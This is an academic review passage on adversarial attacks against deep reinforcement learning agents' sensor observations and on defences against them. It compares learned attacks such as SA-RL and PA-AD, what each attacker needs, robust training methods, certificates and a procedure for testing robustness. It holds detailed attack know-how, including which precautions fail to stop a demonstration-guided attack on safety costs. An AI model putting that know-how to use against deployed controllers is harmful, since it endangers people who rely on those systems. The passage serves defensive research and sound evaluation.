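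Fan and colleagues tested the attack on five simulated tasks with three budgets each. It raised the safety cost more than random perturbations did in 12 of the 15 conditions. In 7 of those 12, it also beat heuristic attacks that use the victim's own estimates of reward and cost. In the other three, it did less harm than random perturbations. They did not compare the attack with SA-RL or PA-AD, so these results do not show how far it falls short of a victim's worst case.

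A test on a small wheeled robot measured more directly how much the attack weakens without the victim's gradients. The average safety cost was 82% of the maximum when the attacker used the gradients and 65% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance in so few runs. MAD weakened much more, from 84% to 35%. The attacker altered the encoded sensor data inside the robot's software, so the test does not show that the attack would work through the camera lens.

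The driving simulator results also show that measuring only the victim's return can miss an attack's effect on safety. At the largest budget, the return fell only slightly, from 257 without an attack to 247, while the average safety cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93.

### What each attacker needs

The table compares the learned attacks. SA-RL, PA-AD and the feature-based attack use the rewards the victim earns under attack. The other two use the task reward, which the attacker collects with its own agent. Russo and Proutiere's DDPG attack has the same requirements as SA-RL. An attacker may also have to avoid detection, which rules out some perturbations that the budget would allow.

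| Attack | Victim's weights | Reward | Simulator | Practice episodes with the victim | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-RL | no | the victim's, at every step | only to run the victim in | thousands on robot tasks | – |
| PA-AD | yes, in training and in the attack | the victim's, at every step | only to run the victim in | thousands on robot tasks | – |
| Two-stage | yes, in the attack | the task's, in training | yes, to train the deceptive policy | none | – |
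| Feature-based | no | the victim's, at every step | only to run the victim in | about 500 in Pong | hand-chosen features |
| Demonstration-guided | no | the task's, in training | yes, to train the attacker's models | none | recordings of safe behaviour |

Keeping an agent's weights secret blocks PA-AD and the two-stage attack in their original form, although an attacker could still try either on a substitute agent. Preventing outsiders from practising on the agent makes SA-RL and the feature-based attack harder, but the results on the small control tasks suggest that a similar agent can partly replace the real one. Neither precaution stops the demonstration-guided attack. To prevent it, the developer would have to withhold recordings of every safe controller for the task.

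## Training agents against learned adversaries

A developer who can train an adversary against an agent can also train the agent to withstand it. The agent's task is harder than the adversary's because only the adversary observes the true state.

### Why memory helps the agent

An attacker faces an ordinary MDP when its victim is fixed, but Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that an agent facing a fixed adversary has a POMDP to solve. The states, actions, rewards and transitions are those of the original task, but the adversary determines the observations, showing ŝ in state s with probability ν(ŝ|s). One observation may fit several true states, so the agent's best response can depend on what it saw and did earlier.

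Suppose the adversary in the corridor with two traps shows the agent a 4 in cell 2 and the true position everywhere else. The agent starts in cell 2 or cell 4 with equal probability and sees 4 in both cases. Without memory, its best response to a 4 is to step left or right with equal probability, which gives an average return of 0.84. An agent with memory can step left the first time it sees a 4. If it started in cell 4, it reaches the goal for a return of 1. If it started in cell 2, it arrives in cell 1, sees a 1 and steps back to the right. Seeing 4 again, it can infer that it is in cell 2 and step right into the goal, for a return of 0.81. Its average return is 0.905.

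The policy with memory that withstood the adversary on Zhang and colleagues' grid came from SARSOP, a program for solving small POMDPs. The policy is a finite-state controller with only eight internal nodes. SARSOP computed it for one fixed adversary, so an adversary that adapted to the controller might do better. Even the best POMDP solvers can't handle tasks as large as those in deep reinforcement learning.

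An agent avoids this difficulty if it trains against an opponent that physically pushes it. The agent still sees the true state, so it faces an ordinary MDP whenever the opponent's policy is fixed.

### Why there may be no best policy

If the adversary adapts to the agent, the agent needs a policy that does well against the worst adversary for that policy. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used their three-state example to prove that, under attack, a stochastic policy can do better than any deterministic one, and there may be no policy that is best in every state.

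The agent can stay or move on to the next state. It is rewarded for moving on in the first state and for staying in the other two. The table gives the value of each policy under the worst adversary for that policy, which can show the agent any state.

| Policy | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay in some states, move on in others | 0 | 0 | 0 |
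| Toss a coin in every state | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The third row covers the other six deterministic policies. Each uses both actions, so the adversary can always show a state that triggers the wrong action. No deterministic policy matches the coin toss in all three states, so randomising can help.

The coin toss isn't the best policy in every state either, because "always stay" earns 100 in the second and third states. To match that, a policy must never move on, even when shown the first state, because the adversary could show that state while the agent is in one of the others. That leaves only "always stay", which earns nothing in the first state. The designer therefore has to trade off returns in different states, for example by maximising the average over the states in which episodes start.

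Whether this conflict arises depends on which observations the adversary may show. Li and colleagues study the case in which no permitted observation changes the best action. The ordinary optimal policy is then best in every state, because it takes the right action whichever permitted observation it receives. The corridor meets this condition when the attacker can misreport the position by one cell, but not by two. Li and colleagues argue that most practical tasks meet it.

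### Penalising changes in behaviour

The theorem behind the MAD attack also led Zhang and colleagues to a defence in 2020. Let D be the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) over all states s and all ŝ in B(s), and let M be the largest absolute reward. In every state, the value lost to the optimal adversary is then at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] M D

The proof treats the attacked policy as a second policy and applies a known limit on how much the values of two similar policies can differ.

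When γ is close to 1, the factor multiplying D is too large for the bound to serve as a guarantee. The bound still suggests a quantity to reduce during training, and SA-PPO is the resulting method.

SA-PPO adds a smoothness penalty to the PPO objective. It uses the KL divergence, which is easier to compute than the total variation distance and limits it from above. Let μᵢ(s) be the mean of torque i and σᵢ the standard deviation of its noise. The penalty for a state s is

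max over ŝ in B(s) of Σᵢ [μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s)]² / (2σᵢ²)

If the agent outputs one torque with σ = 0.5 and an attacker can shift its mean by 0.2, the penalty is 0.08. PPO sums the penalties over the states the agent visits and multiplies the total by a weight κ.

Finding the maximum is the same problem the MAD attack solves, and noisy gradient steps give an approximate answer. Alternatively, a convex relaxation computes an upper bound on how far the network's output can move for any observation in B(s). Training then lowers this bound, which the true maximum can't exceed.

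For a DQN agent, the penalty applies when a perturbed frame brings another action's value too close to that of the agent's original choice. The convex relaxation can also certify a frame by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the agent's action. With a budget of one grey level, Zhang and colleagues certified every frame their agents encountered in Pong and Freeway, 98% in Bank Heist and 48% in Road Runner. No attack within that budget, learned or not, could therefore have lowered the Pong agent's score in those episodes. An ordinary DQN agent attacked with the same budget lost every point in Pong.

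Training a PPO agent directly on attacked observations worked much worse than SA-PPO. On Hopper, even without an attack, the agent earned only 174 after training with a critic attack on half of the steps and 6 after training with it on every step, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary agent. SA-PPO, trained with the noisy gradient steps, kept a normal return on Hopper and raised the worst return over five heuristic attacks from 733 to 1,403. On Humanoid, a simulated body whose observations contain 376 numbers, the worst return rose from 884 to 6,074.

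### Alternating training

The SA-PPO penalty treats all changes of behaviour alike, whether or not they cost the agent any reward. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues proposed to train the agent against an adversary that learns from the lost reward. They call the method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). After giving both networks random weights, it repeats two steps:

1. With the adversary fixed, the agent acts on perturbed observations for one batch, and PPO updates the agent from its rewards.
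2. With the agent fixed, the adversary perturbs observations for a new batch, and PPO updates the adversary from the negated rewards, as in SA-RL.

The agent's value network also has to take the perturbed observation as input. Training worked less well when Zhang and colleagues gave the agent's networks the true state instead.

Neither side finishes learning before the other changes, so the agent never trains against its exact worst case. Alternating training can even cycle. Suppose the corridor adversary shows 4 in cell 2 and 2 in cell 4. The agent's best reply is to swap its responses to these two readings. The adversary can then show 2 in both cell 1 and cell 2, which sends the modified agent left into the trap. The agent's best reply is now its original policy, and the first attack works again.

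Zhang and colleagues report that training converged reliably on their four robot tasks, though progress was uneven. One Hopper agent's return under the RS attack fell from 3,181 after 80% of its training to 2,244 at the end.

Because the agent faces a POMDP, Zhang and colleagues also tried giving it a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. They trained this network on sequences of up to 100 steps. The table gives each agent's worst average return over six attack types: SA-RL and the five attacks they compared it with. Each agent is again the median of 21 training runs.

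| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO trained on critic attacks | 291 | 733 | 447 | −672 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| PPO with LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| ATLA without LSTM | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

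Training on critic attacks made the agent perform worse than ordinary PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, so the strength of the training adversary matters. ATLA without an LSTM beat ordinary PPO but trailed SA-PPO on all four tasks, although the paper's text puts ATLA ahead of SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d. Combining the LSTM, the learned adversary and the penalty gave the best result on every task.

### The network or the policy?

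The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, while training against the learned adversary also discourages policies that are risky even when the network reads its input correctly.

On Ant, the penalty helped far more than adversarial training: the worst return was 2,511 for SA-PPO and 716 for ATLA with an LSTM. This suggests that the network was the main weakness, which is plausible for a task with 111 numbers in each observation. On Walker2d, ATLA with an LSTM did slightly better than SA-PPO, and adding the penalty to ATLA with an LSTM raised the worst return by only 20.

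More smoothing can't fix a weak policy. In the corridor, a policy that responds the same way to readings of 2 and 4 must often step in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit on Hopper, where SA-PPO did not match their ATLA agents at any value of κ they tried. At the largest value, its return without an attack fell to 1,436, less than half the usual figure.

The experiment doesn't separate the two weaknesses cleanly. Training on perturbed observations probably makes the network smoother as well. The combined agent also has an LSTM, which SA-PPO lacks, and the comparison includes no LSTM agent trained with the penalty alone. Some of the rise on Ant from 2,511 to 3,765 may therefore come from memory rather than the learned adversary. An LSTM alone didn't protect the agent, which still had negative returns on both Ant and HalfCheetah.

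### Training against PA-AD

Sun and colleagues kept ATLA's alternating loop but replaced the SA-RL adversary with PA-AD, and called the result PA-ATLA. They report that PA-ATLA needs fewer training steps than ATLA and made Atari agents more robust to perturbations of up to three grey levels.

The table gives the returns of the PA-ATLA agents without an attack and under the most damaging of five attacks: random, MaxDiff, RS, SA-RL and PA-AD.

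| Task | No attack | Worst return | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,449 | 1,529 | SA-RL |
| Walker2d | 4,178 | 2,248 | PA-AD |
| HalfCheetah | 6,289 | 3,840 | PA-AD |
| Ant | 5,469 | 2,986 | PA-AD |

These figures can't be compared directly with ATLA's, because the 2021 tests did not include PA-AD, which lowers the returns of ATLA agents considerably. Under SA-RL, PA-ATLA did slightly worse than ATLA with the LSTM and the penalty on all four tasks, for example 3,694 against 3,765 on Ant. Each method therefore did better than the other against the kind of adversary it had trained with. On Hopper, the most damaging attack on the PA-ATLA agent was the learned attack it had not trained against.

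### Removing the second learner

Alternating training needs separate batches for the agent and the adversary, which roughly doubles the interaction with the environment. Old data is difficult to reuse because the adversary's records show how an earlier version of the agent responded to each false observation, and they go out of date whenever the agent changes.

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this by deriving the adversary from the agent's own value estimates. A record (s, a, r, s′) of true states and the agent's action never goes out of date, because the environment stays the same. From such records, the agent can learn a Q function that, like Q*, includes the effect of later attacks. If the adversary shows ŝ in state s, the agent's expected return is Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q(s, a), and the adversary's is the same number with the sign reversed. One Q function therefore serves both sides, a property that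 Nakanishi and colleagues call symmetric policy evaluation. Their method, virtual alternative training (VALT), works as follows, leaving aside a bonus for random behaviour:

1. It draws a stored record (s, a, r, s′).
2. In s′, it uses the current Q function to find perturbations that lead to a low return.
3. It moves Q(s, a) towards r plus the discounted return under those perturbations.
4. It updates the policy to earn more under the same kind of perturbation.

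The adversary is "soft": it favours damaging observations but sometimes shows others. In VALT-SOFT, the probability of each permitted observation is proportional to exp(−V/α), where V is the agent's expected return after seeing it. If α is 1 and the two permitted observations lead to expected returns of 10 and 8, the adversary shows the second 88% of the time. VALT-EPS mixes the worst observation that PGD can find with uniform random noise.

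The VALT agents learn with SAC. The table gives the worst average return over eight attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries trained with both PPO and SAC. A separate PPO adversary attacks the alternating SAC agent, using PA-AD's director and actor on Ant.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with penalty | 1,528 | 281 | 2,839 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 1,806 | 2,359 | 3,504 | 2,408 |
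| PA-ATLA | 1,020 | 1,625 | 3,235 | 2,700 |
| SAC | 2,979 | 337 | −51 | −1,953 |
| SAC with penalty | 2,947 | 5,180 | 2,026 | 68 |
| SAC, alternating | 3,198 | 1,343 | 1,823 | −354 |
| VALT-SOFT | 2,986 | 4,981 | 3,584 | 2,757 |
| VALT-EPS | 3,212 | 3,442 | 4,647 | 1,487 |

VALT trained for 0.5 million steps on Hopper, 1 million on HalfCheetah, 1.5 million on Walker2d and 3 million on Ant. ATLA trained for 20 million on Ant and 10 million on each of the other tasks. Much of this difference comes from SAC, since an ordinary SAC agent needs no more steps than VALT. The alternating SAC agent is a fairer comparison, and it took between 4 and 11 times as many steps as VALT. VALT-EPS had a higher worst return than that agent on every task, and VALT-SOFT did on every task except Hopper. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that two separate learners have trouble reaching an equilibrium, and that a soft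 adversary makes learning more stable.

The smoothness penalty alone gave a higher worst return than VALT on Walker2d with SAC and on Ant with PPO. On Hopper, even undefended SAC beat every PPO agent in the table, so the choice of learning algorithm can matter more than the defence. PA-ATLA did worse than ATLA on three of the four tasks in these tests, which weakens the case for using PA-AD in training.

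### When the training adversary is too strong

Training against the strongest available adversary can also make an agent worse at its ordinary task. Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a version trained against an adversary that minimises the return. They also developed BAR-PPO, which trains against a weaker adversary. Each cell gives the return without an attack, followed by the worst return over six attacks.

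| Task | PPO | Strongest adversary | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

The strongest adversary made the agents more robust but reduced their ordinary return by 32% to 72%. If no permitted observation changes the best action, ordinary and robust training have the same ideal solution, so the two goals don't conflict. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to how training searches for that solution. PPO improves a policy in small steps and stops where no small step helps. A strong adversary sharply lowers the value of fragile policies, including those that lie between a mediocre robust policy and a better one. In a simple example, about a third of the starting policies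 got stuck at a poor solution.

BAR-PPO's adversary uses the MAD attack, which maximises the change in the agent's action distribution and ignores the return. SA-PPO uses the same attack but penalises the change itself, whereas BAR-PPO trains the agent to maximise the reward it earns when acting on the perturbed observations. BAR-PPO also mixes in the ordinary PPO objective. The MAD attack can therefore be good for training even though it is a poor way to measure an agent's worst case.

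Training against a learned adversary does not always reduce ordinary return by as much as 72%. When nobody attacked them, Zhang and colleagues' ATLA agents without an LSTM earned 14% to 30% less than ordinary PPO, and the ATLA agent with the LSTM and the penalty lost only 6% on Ant. Li and colleagues compared BAR-PPO with other published defences but not with ATLA, so their results don't show which of the two is better.

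A different remedy is to vary the strength of the attack from state to state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for this with a narrow bridge. In open terrain, an agent can recover even if an attacker removes nearly all the information from its observations. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing virtually impossible. If the bridge is the only route to the goal, the agent never earns the reward it could learn from.

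Their attacks must leave part of the reward within reach. Let Q₀ be the best achievable return from a state and action without an attack, and Q₁ the best achievable return under the worst attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent that adapts to it can still earn at least

Q₁ + α(Q₀ − Q₁)

With Q₀ = 100, Q₁ = 20 and α = 0.3, the agent must still be able to earn 44. In the deep-learning version, a trained network estimates the return for each attack strength, and the attacker uses these estimates to set the strength in each state. The direction of the perturbation is a separate choice.

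A lower α also makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the bridge is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, while a longer road is worth 90 and 60. If the attacks push every return down to its permitted minimum, α = 0.3 makes the bridge worth 44 and the road 69, so the agent learns to take the road. With α = 0.9, the values are 92 and 87, and it takes the bridge. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α preserve ordinary performance and give more robust agents than training with a fixed or randomly chosen attack strength. The method covers attacks on both observations and the environment's dynamics, but their grid-world example includes only attacks on the dynamics.

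*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) offers an alternative to training on particular attacks, based on the agent's uncertainty about the true state. In the corridor with k = 2, a reading of 4 could come from cell 2, 4 or 5, and stepping left is correct in two of these cells and wrong in the third. The objective uses the agent's beliefs about the possible true states to balance its ordinary return against the loss from mistaking one state for another. The agent then neither fully trusts the reading nor always assumes the worst.

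## Using learned adversaries to test claims of robustness

Developers who train an agent to resist attacks still need to test whether it does. Learned adversaries are useful for this because they search directly for the worst case. They can disprove a claim of robustness but can't prove one.

### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

Any attack within the budget, even a weak one, gives an upper bound on the victim's worst-case return, because the optimal adversary does at least as much damage.

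The bound is subject to sampling error because testers average over a limited number of episodes. Under the SA-RL attack, the SA-PPO agent on Ant earned an average reward of 2,511 over 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,117. The standard error is about 158, so a cautious tester would put the upper bound at about 2,800.

A lower bound on an agent's worst-case return needs a certificate, which is a proof that covers every permitted perturbation, including those nobody has tried. If an agent has a certified return of 800 and an attack lowers its return to 1,000, its worst-case return lies between 800 and 1,000.

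### Certifying actions

The usual robustness certificate for Atari agents covers one decision at a time. For example, a DQN agent might value its preferred action 0.05 above the next best. If this gap were a linear function of the pixels with weights wᵢ, an attacker who could change each pixel by at most ε could reduce the gap by at most ε Σ|wᵢ|. The action would then be safe whenever ε Σ|wᵢ| was below 0.05.

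A deep network is nonlinear, so a verifier works through it layer by layer. It starts with the range of values the attacker can give each pixel, computes a range that must contain the value of each unit in the next layer, and continues until it has a range for the lead, which is the chosen action's score minus the highest score of any other action. If that whole range is above zero, no permitted perturbation can change the action.

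The ranges a verifier computes can be wider than the real ones. Suppose two hidden units always equal the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The difference between them is always 0, but a verifier that tracks each unit separately computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2. An action without a certificate may therefore still be safe.

Sun and colleagues report that SA-DQN, the DQN agent with the smoothness penalty, has certificates at one grey level for over 98% of its actions in Bank Heist and over 47% in Road Runner.

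These percentages can't be converted into a return, because action certificates guarantee an episode's return only if they cover every decision in it. In an episode of 1,000 decisions, a rate of 98% leaves up to 20 that an attacker might change, and changing one may be enough to lose a life. A changed action also takes the agent into states that the certified episode never visited, where the percentage may be lower.

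### Certifying the return

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) certify the return itself in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number the agent observes at every step, and the certificate applies to this noisy agent. It covers attacks that stay within a limit B for the whole episode, meaning that the squared changes, summed over all observed numbers and steps, may not exceed B².

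The tester first runs the noisy agent without an attacker and estimates the probability p that its return reaches some threshold. Under any attack within the limit, that probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The attack shifts the centre of the noise by at most B, or B/σ standard deviations. The noise hides part of the shift, because the agent could have received the same observations by chance without an attack. The formula gives the probability for the worst case, in which all the noise values that lead to a low return lie on the side the attacker shifts the noise towards. Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved that the bound still holds if the attacker adapts each perturbation to what has happened so far.

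For example, suppose σ is 0.2 and the noisy agent earns at least 2,000 in 99% of episodes. With B = 0.2, it still earns that much in at least 91% of episodes, and with B = 0.4 in at least 63%. If returns can't be negative, the average return with B = 0.2 is at least 0.91 × 2,000, or about 1,800.

The certificate is much less useful for the budgets in the robot tests. On Hopper, an attacker who changes all 11 readings by 0.075 for 1,000 steps reaches a total of 7.9. With σ = 0.2, the guaranteed probability is practically zero. Raising it to 50% would require σ = 3.4, enough noise to overwhelm the normalised readings. A total of 0.4 spread evenly over the episode allows a change of only 0.004 per reading, about a twentieth of the usual budget.

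### Robust agents under a stronger attack

Without a useful certificate, a claim of robustness is only as reliable as the attacks used to test it. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO agents and ATLA agents (the version with an LSTM and a smoothness penalty) with six attacks, of which RS and SA-RL were usually the strongest. Sun and colleagues then ran PA-AD against the same agents with the same budgets.

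| Task | SA-PPO, lowest of six attacks | SA-PPO, PA-AD | ATLA, lowest of six attacks | ATLA, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 856 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 | 1,042 | 3,239 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,512 | 4,806 | 2,576 |
| Ant | 2,511 | −1,296 | 3,765 | 220 |

PA-AD lowered all eight scores. On Ant, the SA-PPO agent had kept more than half of its ordinary return, but under PA-AD it ran backwards. The ATLA agent lost nearly all of its return.

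The new attack, PA-AD, also changed how the two defences compare. On HalfCheetah, ATLA's reward was 1,778 higher than SA-PPO's under the older attacks but only 64 higher under PA-AD, a gap far smaller than the variation between episodes.

Sun and colleagues also attacked three Atari agents trained to be robust. These were SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN, which estimates action values, and RADIAL-A3C, which outputs action probabilities. RADIAL, a training method by Oikarinen and colleagues, computes the range of outputs a network could produce under perturbation, as a verifier does, and penalises the agent when outputs in that range could make it perform worse. Every gradient search took 30 PGD steps, both in the heuristic attacks and in PA-AD's actor. The budgets are in grey levels.

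| Agent | Game | Budget | No attack | Best heuristic | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | Road Runner | 1 | 46,440 | 40,422 | 38,652 |
| SA-DQN | Bank Heist | 1 | 1,237 | 1,233 | 1,237 |
| RADIAL-DQN | Road Runner | 1 | 39,102 | 40,572 | 38,214 |
| RADIAL-DQN | Road Runner | 3 | 39,102 | 9,808 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-DQN | Bank Heist | 3 | 1,060 | 460 | 397 |
| RADIAL-A3C | Road Runner | 3 | 30,854 | 29,936 | 29,768 |
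| RADIAL-A3C | Bank Heist | 3 | 847 | 644 | 620 |

In Road Runner, RADIAL-DQN withstood learned attacks of one grey level but lost almost all of its score to attacks of three. Developers who had relied on heuristic attacks would have thought that it kept a quarter of its score at three grey levels.

RADIAL-A3C lost less than 4% of its Road Runner score at three grey levels, which could be due to chance. SA-DQN scored the same in Bank Heist with and without PA-AD, consistent with its high rate of certified actions. It also kept 83% of its Road Runner score, although more than half of its actions there were uncertified. Either most of the uncertified actions were safe anyway, or PA-AD missed a stronger attack.

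These agents had an easier task than standard Atari agents. Sun and colleagues point out that the agents observe one frame instead of four, which gives an attacker fewer numbers to change. SA-DQN also chooses from at most six actions out of the full set of 18.

### Why one learned adversary is not enough

Sun and colleagues' PA-ATLA agent on Hopper is a counterexample to their suggestion that agents that do well under PA-AD are very likely to withstand other attacks.

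The table compares three attacks on five robustly trained agents. The results for PA-ATLA and ATLA come from Sun and colleagues, and the rest come from Li and colleagues. RADIAL-PPO applies RADIAL to PPO, and WocaR-PPO trains an agent using an estimate of its worst-case value.

| Agent | Task | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | Hopper | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| ATLA | Walker2d | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
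| RADIAL-PPO | Walker2d | 1,239 | 426 | 1,353 |
| SA-PPO | Walker2d | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
| WocaR-PPO | Hopper | 1,171 | 1,452 | 2,124 |

No attack was the strongest in every case. Li and colleagues tested 20 combinations of training method and task in their main comparison. PA-AD gave the lowest return in 10 of them, SA-RL in 7 and RS in 3. For the SA-PPO agent on Walker2d, a tester who used only SA-RL would have reported a worst-case return more than three times the lowest known value. Testing RADIAL-PPO with only PA-AD would have led to a similar error.

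RS is a heuristic attack, yet it reduced the reward of the ATLA agents more than SA-RL did on Walker2d (to 3,239, against 3,663) and HalfCheetah (to 4,806, against 5,058). RS was stronger than SA-RL against five of the 28 agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests, four of which had trained with ATLA. ATLA agents train against SA-RL-type adversaries, so they probably learn to resist the attacks that SA-RL finds most easily. Unless these differences are due to chance, SA-RL missed a stronger attack in these cases.

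### The lowest return, not the average

Sun and colleagues rank agents by their average return over five attacks. This average doesn't measure the worst case, which matters because a real attacker can choose the most effective attack. The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes.

On Walker2d, SA-PPO seems more robust than ATLA by average return across attacks (3,259 against 3,178), but its lowest return is worse (1,042 against 1,224). SA-PPO has the higher average only because random noise is included as an attack, and SA-PPO earns 4,867 under it. Without random noise, SA-PPO averages 2,857 and ATLA 2,991.

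Adding a weak attack can raise the average but never the minimum. Each attack gives an upper bound, and the minimum is the tightest one that the tests support.

### A test procedure

A sound test makes a serious attempt to find the worst case and records how serious the attempt was.

1. Train several victims with the same method and different random seeds. Two runs of the same algorithm can differ widely in robustness, so Zhang and colleagues report the median of 21 agents and Li and colleagues the median of 17. Picking the median agent with cheap attacks saves computation, but it need not be the median under SA-RL, so it is better to run the learned attacks on at least a few victims.
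2. Fix the defence's settings before the final test. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight of SA-PPO's penalty by comparing worst-case returns under all their attacks, which was generous to SA-PPO. A developer who does this with their own method selects for a good test score.
3. Use attacks that fail for different reasons. MAD, RS and PA-AD all need useful gradients, SA-RL has trouble with images, and heuristic attacks don't plan ahead. Random noise serves as a baseline.
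4. Search over the settings of each learned attack, because most settings produce a weak adversary. Zhang and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.3 to 3 times those used in training, two sizes of entropy bonus, and learning rates that did or did not shrink over time.
5. Give each attack the same effort and report it, since an attack with more attempts has an advantage. A useful report gives the number of runs, the steps per run and the total computing time.
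6. If the victim has memory, include it in the attacker's input or give the attacker a recurrent network of its own, since the current state alone doesn't determine the victim's response.
7. Test a range of budgets. RADIAL-DQN's results in Road Runner show how much can change between one grey level and three. In their 2026 paper, Schott and colleagues found that agents trained against one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength, so a test at the training budget alone flatters them.
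8. Run the strongest adversary again on new episodes, to remove the bias that comes from picking the lowest of many averages. The result is the upper bound to report.

Attacking 21 victims with the full procedure, as thoroughly as Andam and colleagues attacked theirs, would take more than three years on one processor, or a little over a day on 1,000.

### Signs that an attack has failed

A high return under attack can mean a robust agent or a broken attack. Some results point to the attack.

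One sign that a learned adversary has trained poorly is that it does less damage than MaxDiff, since a good one could at least reproduce MaxDiff's perturbations. In Seaquest, an ordinary A2C agent kept its full 1,752 points under SA-RL but scored only 46 under MaxDiff, so the agent was fragile and SA-RL had failed to learn an attack.

An optimised attack should also do more damage than random noise. Against RADIAL-DQN in Road Runner, with a budget of three grey levels, noise lowered the score to 23,766, but the MinQ attack left it at 39,866, slightly above the score without an attack. Since noise within the same budget did damage, MinQ's failure was not evidence of robustness. A network's gradients can be too flat or erratic to guide an attack even when perturbations within the budget can change its output greatly. SA-RL doesn't use these gradients, so it is a useful check for this problem.

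An attacker can always leave the observation unchanged, so no competent attack should raise the victim's return. Yet the critic attack raised one ATLA agent's return on Hopper from 2,559 to 3,497. Zhang and colleagues' other attacks lowered that agent's return, and SA-RL reduced it to 976.

If the agent's return under attack rises with the perturbation budget, the adversary needs more training or a better search. Testers can also raise the budget until the observations carry almost no information. If the agent still performs normally on a task that depends on those observations, the attack code probably has a bug.

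The training records can also suggest that a stronger attack exists. If the victim's return is still falling when training ends, the attacker was not trained for long enough. If only one of 200 runs found a strong attack, another 200 might find a stronger one. An attack that passes all these checks may still be far from optimal.

### What testers do now

SA-RL and PA-AD have become standard tests in papers that propose defences for simulated robots. Li and colleagues, Nakanishi and colleagues, and Andam and colleagues all use both attacks. The three papers take their tasks from the same small MuJoCo family, which makes their results easier to compare but provides little evidence about other kinds of agent.

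Some recent work on robust training still leaves learned attacks out of its main tests. Schott and colleagues evaluate their reward-preserving method on HalfCheetah with an attack that follows the critic's gradient back through the agent's network for a single step, much like MinQ. They train three agents per setting and test many attack strengths, which is more than many papers do. But the main tests use the same type of attack as training, so they show robustness to that attack but not how much harm an adversary that plans ahead could do.

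General testing tools rely even more on gradient attacks. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for testing many kinds of reinforcement learning agent. Its example of adversarial testing runs the gradient attack FGSM against a MountainCar agent and maps the positions and speeds at which the attack changes the agent's action. Most of these states lie near the start or where the car is building up speed. The map doesn't show which changes make the agent take longer to reach the goal.

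Gimitest lets users replace the observation after every step, so they can add a learned adversary themselves. It can't yet run tests in parallel, which is a serious limitation for a method that may need hundreds of training runs.

In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024) change one component of the agent's observation at one step of the strategy game CyberStrike, using FGSM by default. If the agent's action changes enough, they simulate the rest of the episode and record outcomes such as who wins. This lets them measure the long-term effect of a single false reading, which they would miss if they checked only whether the action changed.

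Bissey and colleagues leave out chains of attacks, in which several false readings work together, because the number of simulations would grow exponentially. With 10 possible perturbations at each of 50 steps, there are 500 single attacks but about 10⁵² combinations. A learned adversary does not have to try every combination, although it may miss the most damaging one.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

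Ordinary sensor noise isn't chosen to cause harm. On Ant, an ordinary PPO agent kept most of its return under random noise, but PA-AD made its return negative. At a single step, the chance that random errors in 111 readings all have the signs an attacker would choose is about 1 in 10³³. Li and colleagues note that strong malicious attacks are comparatively rare in practice. A developer who rejected every agent that performs badly in the worst case might therefore reject many that would work well.

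Bissey and colleagues propose three conditions for a realistic attack. The false observation must be a possible state of the environment, the change should affect a small, known set of components, and severe attacks should be rare within an episode. The standard ℓ∞ test requires none of these, so the adversary can change every reading at every step, even into combinations that no physical body could produce.

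The objection is convincing if the developer wants to predict performance under known, independent noise. The right test is then to measure the noise and simulate it, because results against a learned adversary don't predict everyday performance.

But real errors are often correlated and poorly understood. A miscalibrated sensor can be wrong in the same direction for a whole episode, and a loose cable can affect several readings at once. Zhang and colleagues cite unavoidable sensing noise as one reason agents that work in simulation fail on real machines. A worst-case guarantee covers every such error within the budget, including those a developer wouldn't think to simulate in a test, and it doesn't require knowing how the errors are distributed.

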